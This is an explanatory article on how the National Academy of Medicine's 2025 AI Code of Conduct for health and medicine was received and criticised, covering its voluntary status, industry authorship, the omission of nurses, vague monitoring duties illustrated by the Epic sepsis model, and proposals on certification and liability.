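# Reception and criticism of the National Academy of Medicine's AI Code of Conduct

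## What the code asks for and what force it has

The AI Code of Conduct is a voluntary framework for people and organisations that develop, buy or use artificial intelligence in American health care and medical research. It appeared in May 2025 in the National Academy of Medicine's *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine*. Its one-page core consists of ten principles, which name the qualities that responsible health AI should have, and six commitments, which are short rules of behaviour. The publication's later chapters cover what the commitments would mean for developers, researchers, hospitals, insurers, patients and federal agencies, and how the sector might put them into practice.

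Hospitals were by then using AI to help read scans, automate paperwork and predict which intensive-care patients would deteriorate, and some of the tools had failed. The National Academy of Medicine describes two failures in its introduction. One was a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, built into a widely used electronic health record system. Researchers found that in practice it missed some cases and raised too many alarms. The other was a model for choosing which patients should get extra support. It used health care costs as a measure of illness, so it selected Black patients at half the rate of White patients who were less sick. There were no national standards for assessing such models before or after hospitals began using them.

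### The academy and its timetable

The National Academy of Medicine is an advisory body that cannot license products, inspect hospitals or fine companies. Powers of that kind belong to government agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. The academy began in 1970 as the Institute of Medicine, under the charter of the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that Congress established in 1863 to advise the nation on science and technology. Its members elect new members for distinguished work in medicine and health. It has a reputation for setting the terms of debate. Its 2001 report *Crossing the Quality Chasm* defined good care as safe, effective, patient-centred, timely, efficient and equitable, and four of those six words reappear among the code's principles.

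Work on the code started in January 2023, according to Healthcare IT News' *National Academy of Medicine drafts code of conduct for AI in healthcare*. A discussion draft published on 8 April 2024, *Artificial Intelligence in Health, Health Care, and Biomedical Science* (Adams, Fontaine and colleagues, 2024), set out both lists and invited comment. The deadline for comments moved from 1 May 2024 (HealthITAnalytics, *National Academy of Medicine publishes AI Code of Conduct draft*) to 30 June, the date given in slides that the project's leaders presented on 12 June (Adams, Mandl and colleagues, 2024, *AI Code of Conduct for Health, Health Care, and Biomedical Science*). The academy announced the finished text on 19 May 2025 in a press release, *AI Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (Korsen, 2025).

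The group that wrote the code, drawn from hospitals, universities, companies and patient advocacy, kept its structure between the draft and the final version but changed some of the wording. Some of these changes matter when reading criticism from 2024. In the draft, "efficient" meant lower costs for the health gained, while in the final text it means better health from fewer resources. The draft added the condition that harm to the natural environment should fall or at least not grow, and the final text says the gains should come without such harm. The word "controls" was added to the definitions of both "safe" and "accountable". The commitments were renamed with verbs, so that "Focus" became "Advance Humanity" and "Benefits" became "Ensure Equity".

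### Why another list of principles

By 2024, federal agencies, medical specialty societies, technology companies and international bodies had all issued AI principles for health care, but nobody had systematically compared them for overlap and completeness. A hospital that wanted to use AI responsibly had to choose among them, and a company selling to many hospitals could expect their choices to differ. The project's leaders described their goal as "governance interoperability", meaning that one organisation's AI rules should make sense to another.

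Adams and colleagues first compared 56 American-focused documents with five marks of socially responsible AI identified in a 2022 literature review (human-centredness, inclusiveness, fairness, transparency and sustainability). They then added four international documents, from the World Health Organization, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Nearly all the documents included fairness and transparency, but fewer included the other three. The list itself did not adequately cover accountability, data protection, safety and continuing assessment.

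Across all 60 documents the editors picked out three weak spots:

- Few documents connected fairness with broad participation, although a tool's designers are more likely to notice bias if the people it affects help to design it.
- Safety checks tended to stop too early. Some models change as they learn, and even a fixed model can lose accuracy when the patients or the ways of working around it change.
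- None of the documents dealt in any substance with the electricity, water and minerals that AI consumes.

The comparison reasonably supports the claim that the existing lists were patchy. But it covers federal guidance only up to May 2023, months after the public release of ChatGPT, and the 2025 text relies on the same review.

The editors also complained that specific rules can go out of date within a few years. Many earlier frameworks required AI to be explainable and its results reproducible, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots, make both hard to deliver. This is part of the case for writing a code in general terms, and it explains much of what critics later found vague.

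### A few simple rules

The other part of the case is a theory about how large systems change. On this view, health care is a complex adaptive system, in which hospitals, clinics, insurers, pharmacies, regulators and patients all make their own decisions and nobody controls the whole. Their decisions affect one another, so a small change in one place can have a large effect elsewhere. If enough participants follow the same few rules, the whole system may change without a central plan.

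Suppose several large hospital groups refused any AI tool whose maker would not publish the tool's error rates. Makers would then have a reason to publish them for every customer, and small clinics that had never asked for them would also benefit.

For simple rules to work, they have to be few, and almost everyone has to accept them. Adams and colleagues wanted rules that were "widely acceptable and broadly incontrovertible". But a rule that nobody objects to usually leaves readers plenty of room to decide what it requires. The evidence for the theory is also thin in health care, where the editors apply it. They say only that simple rules "may" amplify outcomes, and they cite an appendix of the 2001 report rather than giving a worked example from health care.

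### The commitments and the principles

The resulting rules are the six code commitments. The explanations below draw partly on the National Academy of Medicine's chapter on what each commitment would mean for developers.

1. *Advance humanity.* Human health and human connection are the primary aims, and a company that sees a conflict between profit and the commitments should put the commitments first "while still meeting business needs".
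2. *Ensure equity.* Benefits and risks should fall fairly on everyone, which for a developer means representative data and tests for bias both before release and after it.
3. *Engage impacted individuals.* Patients, clinicians and others whom a tool affects should take part as partners at every stage of its life, with real influence over decisions.
4. *Improve workforce well-being.* AI should renew health workers' sense of shared purpose, for instance by taking away inefficient work and mental strain.
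5. *Monitor performance.* Those responsible for a tool should keep checking what it does to health and safety, and should share their methods and results openly, in terms that people can follow.
6. *Innovate and learn.* Organisations should try new tools, design them so that they can spread, learn from one another and raise the standard of practice.

Under the ten code principles, responsible health AI is engaged (it starts from what people need and prefer), safe, effective, equitable, efficient, accessible (everyone with a stake can take part in its development and governance), transparent, accountable, secure and adaptive (results are used to make improvements). The academy adapted this list for AI from its Learning Health System programme, a long-running effort to improve medicine routinely using lessons from its own practice. Some of the definitions are stricter than the adjectives suggest.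 An effective application is one "proven" to achieve the intended improvement, and an equitable one comes with "proof of appropriate steps" towards fairness, though the definitions do not name anyone to judge the proof.

In the framework chapter, the National Academy of Medicine connects the principles and commitments in a grid, with principles down the side and commitments across the top. The principles are values, which the commitments help people apply when making decisions. The chapter explains one square of the grid, where "Secure" meets the first commitment, on health and human connection. The two are linked because a leak of medical data can damage both a patient's mental well-being and the patient's trust in caregivers. Other connections can be inferred. For example, a hospital that monitors its sepsis model and publishes the results is acting on the fifth commitment and making the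 tool safer, more transparent and more accountable.

### From agreement to practice: the Tight-Loose-Tight model

To put its lists into clinical practice, the AI Code of Conduct adapts the Tight-Loose-Tight management model, which it credits to a 2005 work by Caldwell and colleagues. Leaders agree firmly on goals, local organisations decide how to reach them, and everyone then measures and reports the results by common standards. The sepsis tool can illustrate the three stages, although the Code does not use it this way.

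In the first tight stage, policy makers, technology firms, health leaders and advocacy groups agree on the vision, the goals, and the accompanying laws and standards. The code's principles and commitments belong to this stage. For a sepsis tool, the agreement would need to be much more specific than "safe" and "effective". It would need to set out how many cases the tool may miss, how many false alarms a ward can tolerate before staff start to ignore them, and what the maker must show before a hospital buys it. The National Academy of Medicine also places the alignment of state and federal rules in this stage, arguing that a patchwork is costly for small companies and protects patients unevenly.

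The hospital is in charge of the loose stage. Through local governance, meaning its own policies, committees and checks on AI, it would test the sepsis model on its own patients, set the level of risk that triggers an alert, decide which nurse or doctor receives it, train the staff and make someone answerable for the outcome. Two hospitals could reasonably make different choices. The paper's example is a rural hospital that cares for many migrant farm workers and has to adapt its AI tools to their languages and to the difficulty of reaching them after a visit. Regulators can also experiment at this stage, through "sandboxes" that exempt a product from a particular rule while officials watch what happens.

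The AI Code of Conduct acknowledges that local discretion is less useful to a hospital without the staff to exercise it. It warns that small, rural and poorly funded organisations may either go without AI or adopt it without proper control. It suggests a programme similar to the federal regional centres that helped doctors adopt electronic records.

In the second tight stage, which draws on World Health Organization guidance, the hospital reports how the tool performed in a form that others can compare. For a sepsis model, the report would cover how well it separates patients who go on to develop sepsis from those who do not, whether its predicted risks match the real ones, whether it works equally well for different groups of patients, and whether patients do better with it than without it. The findings then go back to the people who set the standards in the first stage. A weakness like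 the one researchers found in the actual sepsis model would show up in reports from one hospital after another, and the maker would have to account for it.

Much of this design was still missing in 2025, according to the paper. No body was responsible for codifying standards for evaluating health AI, no national standard covered all of a hospital's local governance, and the lack of common metrics made assessments hard to compare. Hospitals could start the loose stage immediately, but the two tight stages depended on standards that still had to be written.

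### Voluntary by design

The code is soft law, meaning it sets expectations that no court or regulator enforces. The National Academy of Medicine intended this, writing that "the expectation is not of wholesale adoption" and calling the framework a "touchstone" against which an organisation can check its own rules for gaps. Part of its reasoning is that people support what they have helped to create, so a hospital would be less attached to the six commitments if it copied them without working out its own values.

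The chapters on the framework, the change model and the priority actions contain no signatories, deadlines, penalties or other provisions for noncompliance. In the chapter on priority actions, the National Academy of Medicine names the parties who should be involved in each action, such as federal agencies for standard measures of bias, but it offers the actions "for consideration". The wording is firmer elsewhere, as in the statement that developers "must embrace a people-centered approach".

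The book passed peer review, and the National Academy of Medicine presents it as worthy of public attention. But according to the front matter, publication is not an endorsement of the conclusions, and the views are those of the individual contributors. The code is therefore not a formal consensus position of the academy. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation correctly called it a "non-binding resource" when announcing its alignment with the code (AAMI 2025), and HealthExec's *Healthcare AI now*, a trade-press round-up, likewise described it as not legally binding.

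Soft law can gain legal force if others write it into binding instruments. The AI Code of Conduct suggests that clinicians with a say in purchasing could use contracts to make suppliers disclose how far their models meet the code. It also proposes certification but does not include a scheme for it. It leaves detailed instructions to others, including the Coalition for Health AI, which writes technical guidance for health systems.

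The code also promises continuing review, with revisions as the technology and experience with the code require. No revision had appeared by the summer of 2026. The academy's catalogue still offered the 2025 edition in May, and in July the National Academy of Medicine's *Health Care Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct* page listed no successor. According to that page, the project was due to end in December 2025, and other projects might grow out of it. On 28 September 2026 the National Academy of Medicine published a commentary on how to assess emerging biomedical technologies, including AI, but it does not amend the code.

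## Whether the code speaks for the whole health sector

The code is voluntary, so its influence depends largely on whether doctors, nurses, patients, hospitals and companies regard it as their own. Its supporters think these groups should, because each loses something when they follow different rules.

### The case for a shared reference

Kevin Johnson, a professor of biomedical informatics and paediatrics and one of the code's 21 authors, compares health AI with the spread of electronic health records. He argues that everyone is building tools but there is no "shared playbook" for making them safe, fair and useful, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn professor co-authors National Academy of Medicine AI code of conduct*. Hospitals, companies and agencies are moving quickly in different directions, so they duplicate one another's work, nobody is sure who is accountable, and some patients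 are better protected than others.

Suppose fifty hospitals buy the same program for writing clinical notes. Each sends the maker its own questionnaire and runs its own tests, so the maker answers much the same questions fifty times. A hospital and the maker may still each assume that the other will test whether the program garbles the notes of patients who speak little English. A common reference gives both sides the same list of duties to divide before the sale, though they still have to do the testing themselves.

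Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, had a similar experience. Andrew Bindman, its chief medical officer, who also helped write the code, described the case at a webinar in June 2025, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AI Code of Conduct Addresses Patient Engagement, Performance Monitoring* (2025). Clinicians had noticed that a note-writing tool performed inconsistently when the conversation was not in English. Kaiser ran special tests, found faults, stopped using the tool in those conversations and had the vendor correct it. A small clinic using the same tool might not have the staff to find the problem, so it would benefit if Kaiser published its results, as called for in the fifth commitment. Bindman also argued that inconsistent standards could be hardest on organisations with few resources, which are among those with the most to gain from AI.

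Philip Payne, an author who works on AI research at Washington University, said at the same webinar that researchers need ways to share their failures as well as their successes. Otherwise each team has to discover known pitfalls for itself.

All three of these supporters helped to write the code, so their praise is better evidence of what its authors hoped for than of how the sector received it. Praise from outsiders carries more weight. In *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence*, Cary, Russell and colleagues (2026) call the code "a significant milestone" and argue that it can help health systems that adopt AI without proper oversight. None of the paper's eight authors appears among the code's authors, editors, contributors or working-group members. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, which announced its alignment with the code in 2025,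 is less of an outsider, because Timothy Hsu, one of the working-group members whom the National Academy of Medicine thanks in the front matter, came from the association.

### What the public comments showed

The National Academy of Medicine invited comments on the draft in April 2024 and ran an online survey. Federal agencies, industry coalitions and professional associations also asked for presentations, where attendees commented in person. The academy said the responses came from groups including clinicians, researchers, AI developers, patients and their families, manufacturers, ethicists and standards bodies.

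The survey asked about six qualities of the principles and commitments. People could answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no", and add an explanation. The vast majority found both lists relevant, clear and concise, and a smaller majority found them complete, robust and adaptable. But only about half thought the lists were enough to focus attention and action on the issues that will decide whether AI in health care benefits people.

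The academy writes that it expected this result because it had always presented the draft as a starting point. It had already planned a second phase, in which working groups would spell out what each commitment meant for developers, hospitals, patients and others. Their work went into the fifth chapter of the finished book. The academy does not report asking respondents whether the longer text addressed their concern.

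The six commitments hardly changed from the draft. They have new short names, but three kept exactly the same wording. The first now refers to "connection" instead of "human connection", and the sixth adds a reference to "scalable design". The academy attributes its edits to the survey, the presentations, the working groups and continuing expert advice, but does not trace any edit to a particular comment.

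The survey is hard to weigh because the academy published no numbers, including how many people answered or how many belonged to each group, and did not report whether patients and developers disagreed. A majority of forty hospital executives would look the same in its summary as a majority of four thousand nurses. People who answer a survey about a draft code are also likely to be unusually interested in the subject, so the results are fair evidence that interested people found the draft sensible but weak evidence of what everyone else thought.

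### The authors and their interests

The finished code is not a consensus of the health sector. The National Academy of Medicine's disclaimer attributes the views in it to the contributors themselves, not to their employers. Google, Microsoft and the insurer UnitedHealth Group have therefore made no commitment to the code, even though their executives helped write it. The outside reviewers did not endorse it either. According to the academy, they commented on a draft and did not see the final version.

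Most of the 21 authors are senior figures at large institutions. They include the heads of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, as well as CNN's chief medical correspondent. None lists a small or rural hospital as an affiliation, although the academy worries that such hospitals will struggle to manage AI. Three people led the group: Gianrico Farrugia of the Mayo Clinic, Roy Jakobs of the medical technology company Philips, and Bakul Patel of Google, who previously directed digital health work at the Food and Drug Administration.

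Another 22 people took part in the working groups. Five came from companies (Philips, Pfizer, Tempus, Innovaccer and Datavant), one from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and one from the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group. Most of the others worked at universities and hospitals.

The National Institutes of Health, the federal medical research agency, funded the code together with three charitable foundations, and no company appears among the funders. The foundations were the California Health Care Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation.

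Nine of the 21 authors worked for a technology or insurance company or had founded one. The table, based on the National Academy of Medicine's author information, lists those nine, together with Farrugia and Eric Topol, a cardiologist who advises AI companies.

| Author | Position | Interests disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Roy Jakobs (co-lead) | Chief executive, Philips | None |
| Bakul Patel (co-lead) | Senior director, Google | Employment by Google |
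| Gianrico Farrugia (co-lead) | Chief executive, Mayo Clinic | None |
| Eric Horvitz | Chief scientific officer, Microsoft | Employment by Microsoft; federal advisory role on AI |
| Peter Lee | President, Microsoft Research | Employment by Microsoft |
| Wyatt Decker | Chief physician, UnitedHealth Group | None |
| Suchi Saria | Professor, Johns Hopkins; founder, Bayesian Health | Stock in Bayesian Health and four other companies; federal research grants |
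| Kedar Mate | Co-founder, Qualified Health | Role at Qualified Health, a generative AI company |
| Deven McGraw | Chief regulatory and privacy officer, Citizen Health | Employment by Citizen Health and a minority shareholding |
| Philip Payne | Chief health AI officer, BJC Healthcare and Washington University Medicine; founder of several digital health companies | None |
| Eric Topol | Executive vice-president, Scripps Research | Adviser to Abridge, Tempus Labs and Pheno.ai |

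The disclosures are inconsistent. The academy asked for business relationships that might be relevant, including employment. The Microsoft and Google authors listed their jobs, but the chief executive of Philips and the UnitedHealth executive disclosed nothing. Nor did Payne, whose biography also mentions advisory roles with health companies and venture capital firms. Each disclosure follows a biography that describes the person's work, so these ties were hardly concealed, but anyone who read only the disclosures would underestimate the industry's part in the code. The front matter does not explain how the academy handled the conflicts it knew of, such as whether authors stepped back from passages that affected their employers.

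### Companies as co-authors

Private companies control most aspects of AI, and the technology changes faster than legislatures can act, so the National Academy of Medicine argues that governing it will require working with these companies. The maker of a model usually knows far more than its customers about the data behind it, so a promise to disclose data sources is hard to keep without the maker's cooperation. Developers can also warn when a rule requires something nobody can yet build, such as a chatbot that reliably explains every answer. In the chapter on applying the code, the National Academy of Medicine calls developers' participation in writing industry standards "foundational".

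One objection is that companies help to write the rules they are supposed to follow. They can weaken those rules without doing anything improper, by choosing a general phrase over a measurable one or a recommendation over a duty. This is a general argument against industry self-regulation, not a finding about this code. Cary and colleagues criticise the code on other grounds.

The National Academy of Medicine accepts much of the argument. It warns that competition can lead companies to put speed before safety and profit before ethics. It also concludes from the certification of electronic health records that a certifier has the wrong incentives when it depends on developers for its fees.

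The National Academy of Medicine also cites Access Now's 2020 resignation from the Partnership on AI to show how difficult self-governance is for technology companies whose incentives are misaligned. The partnership, whose members included technology companies, began in 2016 to develop guidance on AI and inform public policy. Horvitz, one of the two Microsoft authors, co-founded it. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, said it had not found that the partnership changed the companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. The example suggests that including patients or campaigners alongside the companies may not be enough to change what the companies do.

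It is harder to tell whether companies softened the code. The advice that developers should put the commitments first "while still meeting business needs" would suit a company, but the published text does not show who proposed it. Other passages are less favorable to the industry. The National Academy of Medicine suggests that the federal agency in charge of Medicare could forbid health plans from using AI to deny claims in ways that harm patients, although a UnitedHealth executive was among the authors. It also suggests that buyers could use contracts to make developers liable for harmful errors in a model's output. But these measures are suggestions for regulators and customers, and no company had to accept them to take part.

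### Patients

At the June 2025 webinar, Grace Cordovano, an author who runs an advocacy service for people with cancer and other serious illnesses, called the code one of the first major health AI efforts to "authentically represent" patients and those who care for them, Healthcare Innovation reported. Cordovano pointed out that the code treats patients as co-creators of health AI and demands that developers and health systems explain which tools they use, what data go into them and how well they perform.

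The text supports much of this. Andrea Downing, who co-founded the patient group The Light Collective, was a contributor, and the academy cites the group's work several times. The patients' part of the fifth chapter contains some of the boldest ideas in the book. Patients might have:

- a directory of the AI tools that each health system uses to support clinical decisions
- a right to opt out of AI, especially if it raises the cost of their care without much improving the outcome
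- access to any AI output that influenced decisions about their care
- representatives with a legally enforceable duty of loyalty to patients, and real authority when the interests of industry or a hospital conflict with theirs.

However, the National Academy of Medicine presents most of these as things that patients and their advocates could campaign for, not as duties for hospitals or developers. For example, the code describes a directory as useful but does not require one, so a hospital could refuse a patient who asked for it.

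Patients also had little part in writing the code. Cordovano is the only one of the 21 authors whose main work is patient advocacy, while at least nine are doctors. That balance is no better than in the studies of diagnostic AI covered by a review the academy itself cites, where patients' perspectives were half as likely to appear as clinicians'. None of the 22 working-group members is listed with a patient organisation, while seven are listed with companies, an investment firm or a trade group.

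### Nurses

None of the authors' biographies describes a nurse. In their commentary on the finished 2025 text, Cary and colleagues welcome the code but call its failure to name nurses as a distinct profession "a significant oversight".

They base their argument on what nurses do. Nurses are the largest group in the health workforce. They enter much of the information in electronic health records, so they know which entries are reliable enough for a model to learn from. They see whether a new tool fits into the working day. They are also often the last people who can catch a bad recommendation before it affects a patient. When a sepsis model raises a false alarm, for example, a nurse may well have to leave another patient to check.

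The code refers instead to "clinicians" and "the workforce". Cary and colleagues fear that such broad terms will hide nurses' role and prolong their absence from decisions about AI. A hospital could fill the clinical seats on its AI committee with doctors and still believe that it had followed the code. Cary and colleagues want health systems to put nursing leaders on these committees and give them protected time, training and access to each model's input and output data. They cite nurse-led work on predicting sepsis and falls, in which nurses' knowledge made the predicted risks more accurate, but concede that more evidence is needed. They also include a table of practical details that the code leaves open.

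One reply is that the six commitments do not name any profession. If they named nurses, then pharmacists, social workers and case managers could reasonably ask to be named too, and naming them all would make a short set of rules long. Cary and colleagues agree that these other groups should also have a say. The third commitment already includes nurses among "impacted individuals", and the National Academy of Medicine recommends local governance bodies that include everyone with a stake in the AI.

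This is a good defence of the one-page core but a poor one of the rest of the book, which runs to 206 pages, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian, and has a separate section on the workforce. In that section the word "nurses" appears only in a World Health Organization estimate that the world will be short of 14 million health workers by 2030. The National Academy of Medicine pays closer attention to doctors. It considers, for instance, what would happen to radiologists if AI took over the easy scans and left them only the difficult ones. On education, it discusses medical school admissions, curricula and board certification, but gives nursing and the allied health professions a single sentence, which notes that guidance on AI for them is limited.

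The priority actions for the fourth commitment also do not list nurses or other frontline staff among the people who should carry them out. The National Academy of Medicine names developers, health systems, insurers and researchers as the parties involved in creating good working environments, and professional societies appear only under training.

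## Whether a broad, voluntary code can change practice

Critics can doubt the code's practical effect because its wording is too broad for anyone to tell compliance from breach, nobody has to follow it, and nobody checks whether those who claim to follow it do. Fixing one of these problems would leave the others in place. For example, more precise wording would not lead to inspections of the hospitals that sign the code, and inspections would achieve little if inspectors had to assess a promise as broad as "advance humanity".

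### Wording that fits almost any conduct

Sage Bionetworks, a non-profit that runs data-sharing platforms for medical research, responded to the academy's request for comments on the draft, then published its view of each principle and commitment in June 2024. Novakowski, Doerr and colleagues (2024) praised the draft's relevance, brevity and adaptability, but thought the wording of many of the principles, if not most, should be more robust and complete.

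Many of their objections were about who would do what. They asked who would decide whether a tool put human health first, and suggested a regulator, an oversight board or professional societies. They also asked whether the developer, the buyer or the user would monitor the tool, and who had to find information "understandable". They questioned whether everyone would have to wait for the courts to settle who was liable for harm, or whether the code could set out a chain of funding, ownership and liability. They also wanted to know what sharing results "openly" meant, since it could refer to a central archive, a private website or a document available on request.

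The National Academy of Medicine barely changed the commitments, so most of its answers are in the longer chapters of the 2025 text. Its clearest answer is to the question "understandable to whom?" The academy asks for performance reports that the public, patients and their caregivers can understand, and describes one-page labels listing a model's data sources, uses and risks for clinicians. On openness, it mentions a source of information similar to ClinicalTrials.gov, the public register of clinical studies, but does not make anyone responsible for building it.

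The National Academy of Medicine's other answers are less complete. In the chapter on applying the code, it asks developers and health systems to monitor performance and leaves them to agree on how to divide the work. It proposes standards for judging whether a tool serves human health, but does not say who should apply them. In the same chapter, it says health systems have a "central role" in dealing with legal and financial responsibility for harm, but does not divide that responsibility between them and developers.

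Cary and colleagues found similar gaps in the finished text. Their 2026 commentary includes a five-step plan for hospital leaders, and for three of the steps they identify something the code leaves open.

| What the code leaves open | What Cary and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|
| Decision rights, such as who may approve or stop a tool | A committee with a written charter, a register of models, levels of risk and a formal decision at each stage from design to monitoring |
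| Staff competencies, and agreed measures of problems such as excessive alerts and moral distress | Training in basic concepts, in interpreting results and in governing AI, with refreshers after 30 and 90 days and then every quarter |
| The frequency and thresholds of monitoring | Reviews at 30 and 90 days and then every quarter, covering accuracy, differences between patient groups, staff workload and any decline over time |

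Cary and colleagues want a hospital to decide in advance how far an AI tool's performance can fall before someone has to act, but even they do not suggest a figure. Some of this vagueness is hard to avoid, because a well-staffed ward can cope with more false alarms than a short-staffed one.

### A hospital buys a sepsis alert

A study of the best-known sepsis model shows how much a hospital would have to decide for itself. In *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the Epic Sepsis Model, part of a widely used electronic record system, on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, a university health system. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these, about one in eight, involved sepsis. Only 183 of the patients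 with sepsis it caught had not received timely antibiotics, and these are the patients an alert is most likely to help.

The researchers also measured how well the model ranked patients with sepsis above those without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.63, while Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic was overhauling the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan figures therefore describe an older version, but local testing matters at least as much for the newer one, because its performance may vary when each hospital trains it separately.

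Suppose a hospital buys a sepsis alert today and gets the Michigan results. Under the National Academy of Medicine's explanation of "Monitor Performance" for health systems, the hospital should keep measuring the alert's performance, check the quality of its input data and watch for staff who rely on it too heavily. It should report the results openly, including any harm, and adjust or retire the alert "as needed". It can also expect the maker to disclose the product's performance and the origin and dates of its training data.

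The hospital still has to decide alone whether missing 67% of cases is a good enough reason to switch the alert off. It also has to decide how often to measure, how large a gap between patient groups it will accept, and when sepsis begins, which affects how many cases count as missed. Two hospitals could reasonably say that they had honoured the fifth commitment even if one published the figures and kept the alert because it occasionally catches a patient whom the staff have overlooked, while the other retired it because seven alerts in eight waste a nurse's time.

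The commitment does have some content, because a hospital that never measured anything could not meet it. A hospital has to look at the results, but it does not have to act on any particular result.

### The authors' replies

The National Academy of Medicine calls the code's principles and commitments "intentionally high level" and leaves the detailed guides to industry groups and individual organisations, because it believes people support what they help create. Nurses and doctors who have debated when a sepsis alert should sound may well respond to it more readily than staff who were given a threshold set by outsiders.

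This argument is stronger for some decisions than for others. Staff can usefully help choose the alert level, but they gain little from defining a missed case themselves, and if every hospital uses its own definition, nobody can compare the results.

The final "tight" stage of the code's plan for change is meant to address the complaint that nobody checks compliance, but it depends on common measures that had not yet been written. The National Academy of Medicine accepts that no single measure suits every kind of health AI.

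Until the measures exist, the National Academy of Medicine relies partly on behavioural economics. It wants incentives, defaults and framing that make the preferred choice easier or more rewarding. For example, a company could deliver its sepsis alert with a monitoring dashboard already switched on, so that a hospital would have to turn it off to avoid monitoring the alert. This would require no law or inspector, but the company would have to consider the dashboard worth building.

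### Certification to the commitments

The National Academy of Medicine addresses the lack of checks most directly by proposing certification. Its proposed priority actions include independent evaluation, certification to the code commitments, and public reporting of certification status. It lists the Food and Drug Administration, the National Institutes of Health and the federal health IT office among the agencies to involve. It does not specify whether products or organisations would be certified, what the test would be or who would pay for it.

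An examiner would first have to turn each commitment into something testable. "Monitor Performance" could become a requirement to publish missed cases and false alarms every quarter, but a test for "Advance Humanity" is much harder to think of.

The National Academy of Medicine draws five lessons from the federal certification of electronic health records, based on a 2024 paper by Ratwani and colleagues:

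1. Test products in realistic settings and on realistic data. The Epic model's results in Michigan show how far performance on a hospital's own patients can fall below the maker's figures.
2. Deal with the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay the certifier. A certifier that fails too many products may lose customers to a more lenient one.
3. Publish evidence that a product meets the standard, and do not rely only on the developer's word.
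4. Repeat the certification periodically. A sepsis model that passed three years ago may since have changed, and so may the patients.
5. Keep checking products after they go on sale, both to make sure that they still deserve the certificate and to support hospitals' own oversight.

Applying these lessons would make a certificate more trustworthy but would not create demand for it. Under a 2009 law, doctors and hospitals could earn federal payments for the "meaningful use" of certified health records, which gave them a strong reason to avoid uncertified products. A certificate for following the code would need a similar incentive from an agency, an insurer or a group of large buyers.

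### Accreditation

Accreditors could provide some of that push. Hospitals must pass accreditation or a state inspection to be paid by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, so they take accreditors' standards seriously. The National Academy of Medicine suggests that accreditors such as the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, could add AI safety controls to their expectations as the controls mature.

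The Joint Commission already offered an optional certificate for the responsible use of health data when the code appeared. The certificate covers privacy, limits on use, openness with patients and the organisation's process for validating algorithms. A hospital with a poor sepsis alert could in principle earn it if the hospital had a sound process for testing the alert.

In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on using AI responsibly. Its subjects include governance, continuing quality checks, bias, staff training and the confidential reporting of safety incidents. This guidance was voluntary too, although the two organisations planned to follow it with a certification programme.

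Its overlap with the code does not prove that the code influenced it. The coalition's own 2023 blueprint was meant to help inform the academy's work, according to Healthcare IT News. The coalition may therefore have had some influence on the code.

### Contracts and liability

A purchasing contract can bind a company without an accreditor's help, but companies also use contracts to protect themselves. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) gives an example from Alabama, where a death led to a lawsuit over software that screens people for heart problems. The company that made the software escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

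The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the country, published a framework for liability in clinical AI on 29 October 2026. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) notes that it builds on the AMA's earlier guidance on governance. The framework divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems. It also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). Such clauses can make a customer cover the cost of claims against the vendor. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when they have little control over how the tools are built and deployed.

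Two weeks later the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect doctors who use an AI product as intended, Bettelheim reports. A hospital, insurer or vendor that required a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance.

This answers the liability question that Novakowski and colleagues raised in 2024, but it is not neutral, since it would move the cost of errors away from the AMA's own members. Others in the dispute also favour rules that would suit them. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do the monitoring. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, opposes monitoring rules that add burdens after a product goes on sale regardless of its actual risk. All of them could endorse "Monitor Performance", because it does not set each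 side's share of the work, which a statute or contract would have to do.

Courts might also treat the code as evidence of what a careful hospital does. In a lawsuit over a missed case of sepsis, the patient's lawyer could point out that the hospital had never tested its sepsis alert, although prominent experts had advised hospitals to monitor such tools. The hospital could reply that the academy did not expect wholesale adoption. The lawyer's case would be weaker if the hospital had monitored the alert and made a debatable decision.

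### Small and rural hospitals

A small hospital can endorse the six commitments as easily as a large one, but it may lack the staff and money to carry them out. Monitoring calls for close collaboration between clinicians, administrators, IT staff, biostatisticians, model developers and regulators, according to research quoted by the National Academy of Medicine. The committee recommended by Cary and colleagues includes data scientists and compliance professionals. A rural hospital may employ none of these specialists. Fitting a complex predictive model into existing systems can also cost hundreds of thousands of dollars over time, according to the National Academy of Medicine, and many estimates include only the initial expense.

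Small hospitals also have too few patients to monitor an alert properly on their own. If sepsis is as common as it was in the Michigan study, a hospital with 500 stays a year will see about 33 cases a year, or eight a quarter. The alert might miss three of them in one quarter and five in the next, and nobody could tell whether it was getting worse or the difference was due to chance. Comparing its accuracy for different groups of patients would be even harder. The hospital would have to combine its results with those of other hospitals, and they would all need to measure the same things in the same way.

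Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, said in early 2024 that the country had no scalable plan to support providers that could not set up governance committees and monitoring dashboards, such as critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. Healthcare IT News included the remark in its report on the draft code, but Anderson was describing the sector in general, not criticizing the code.

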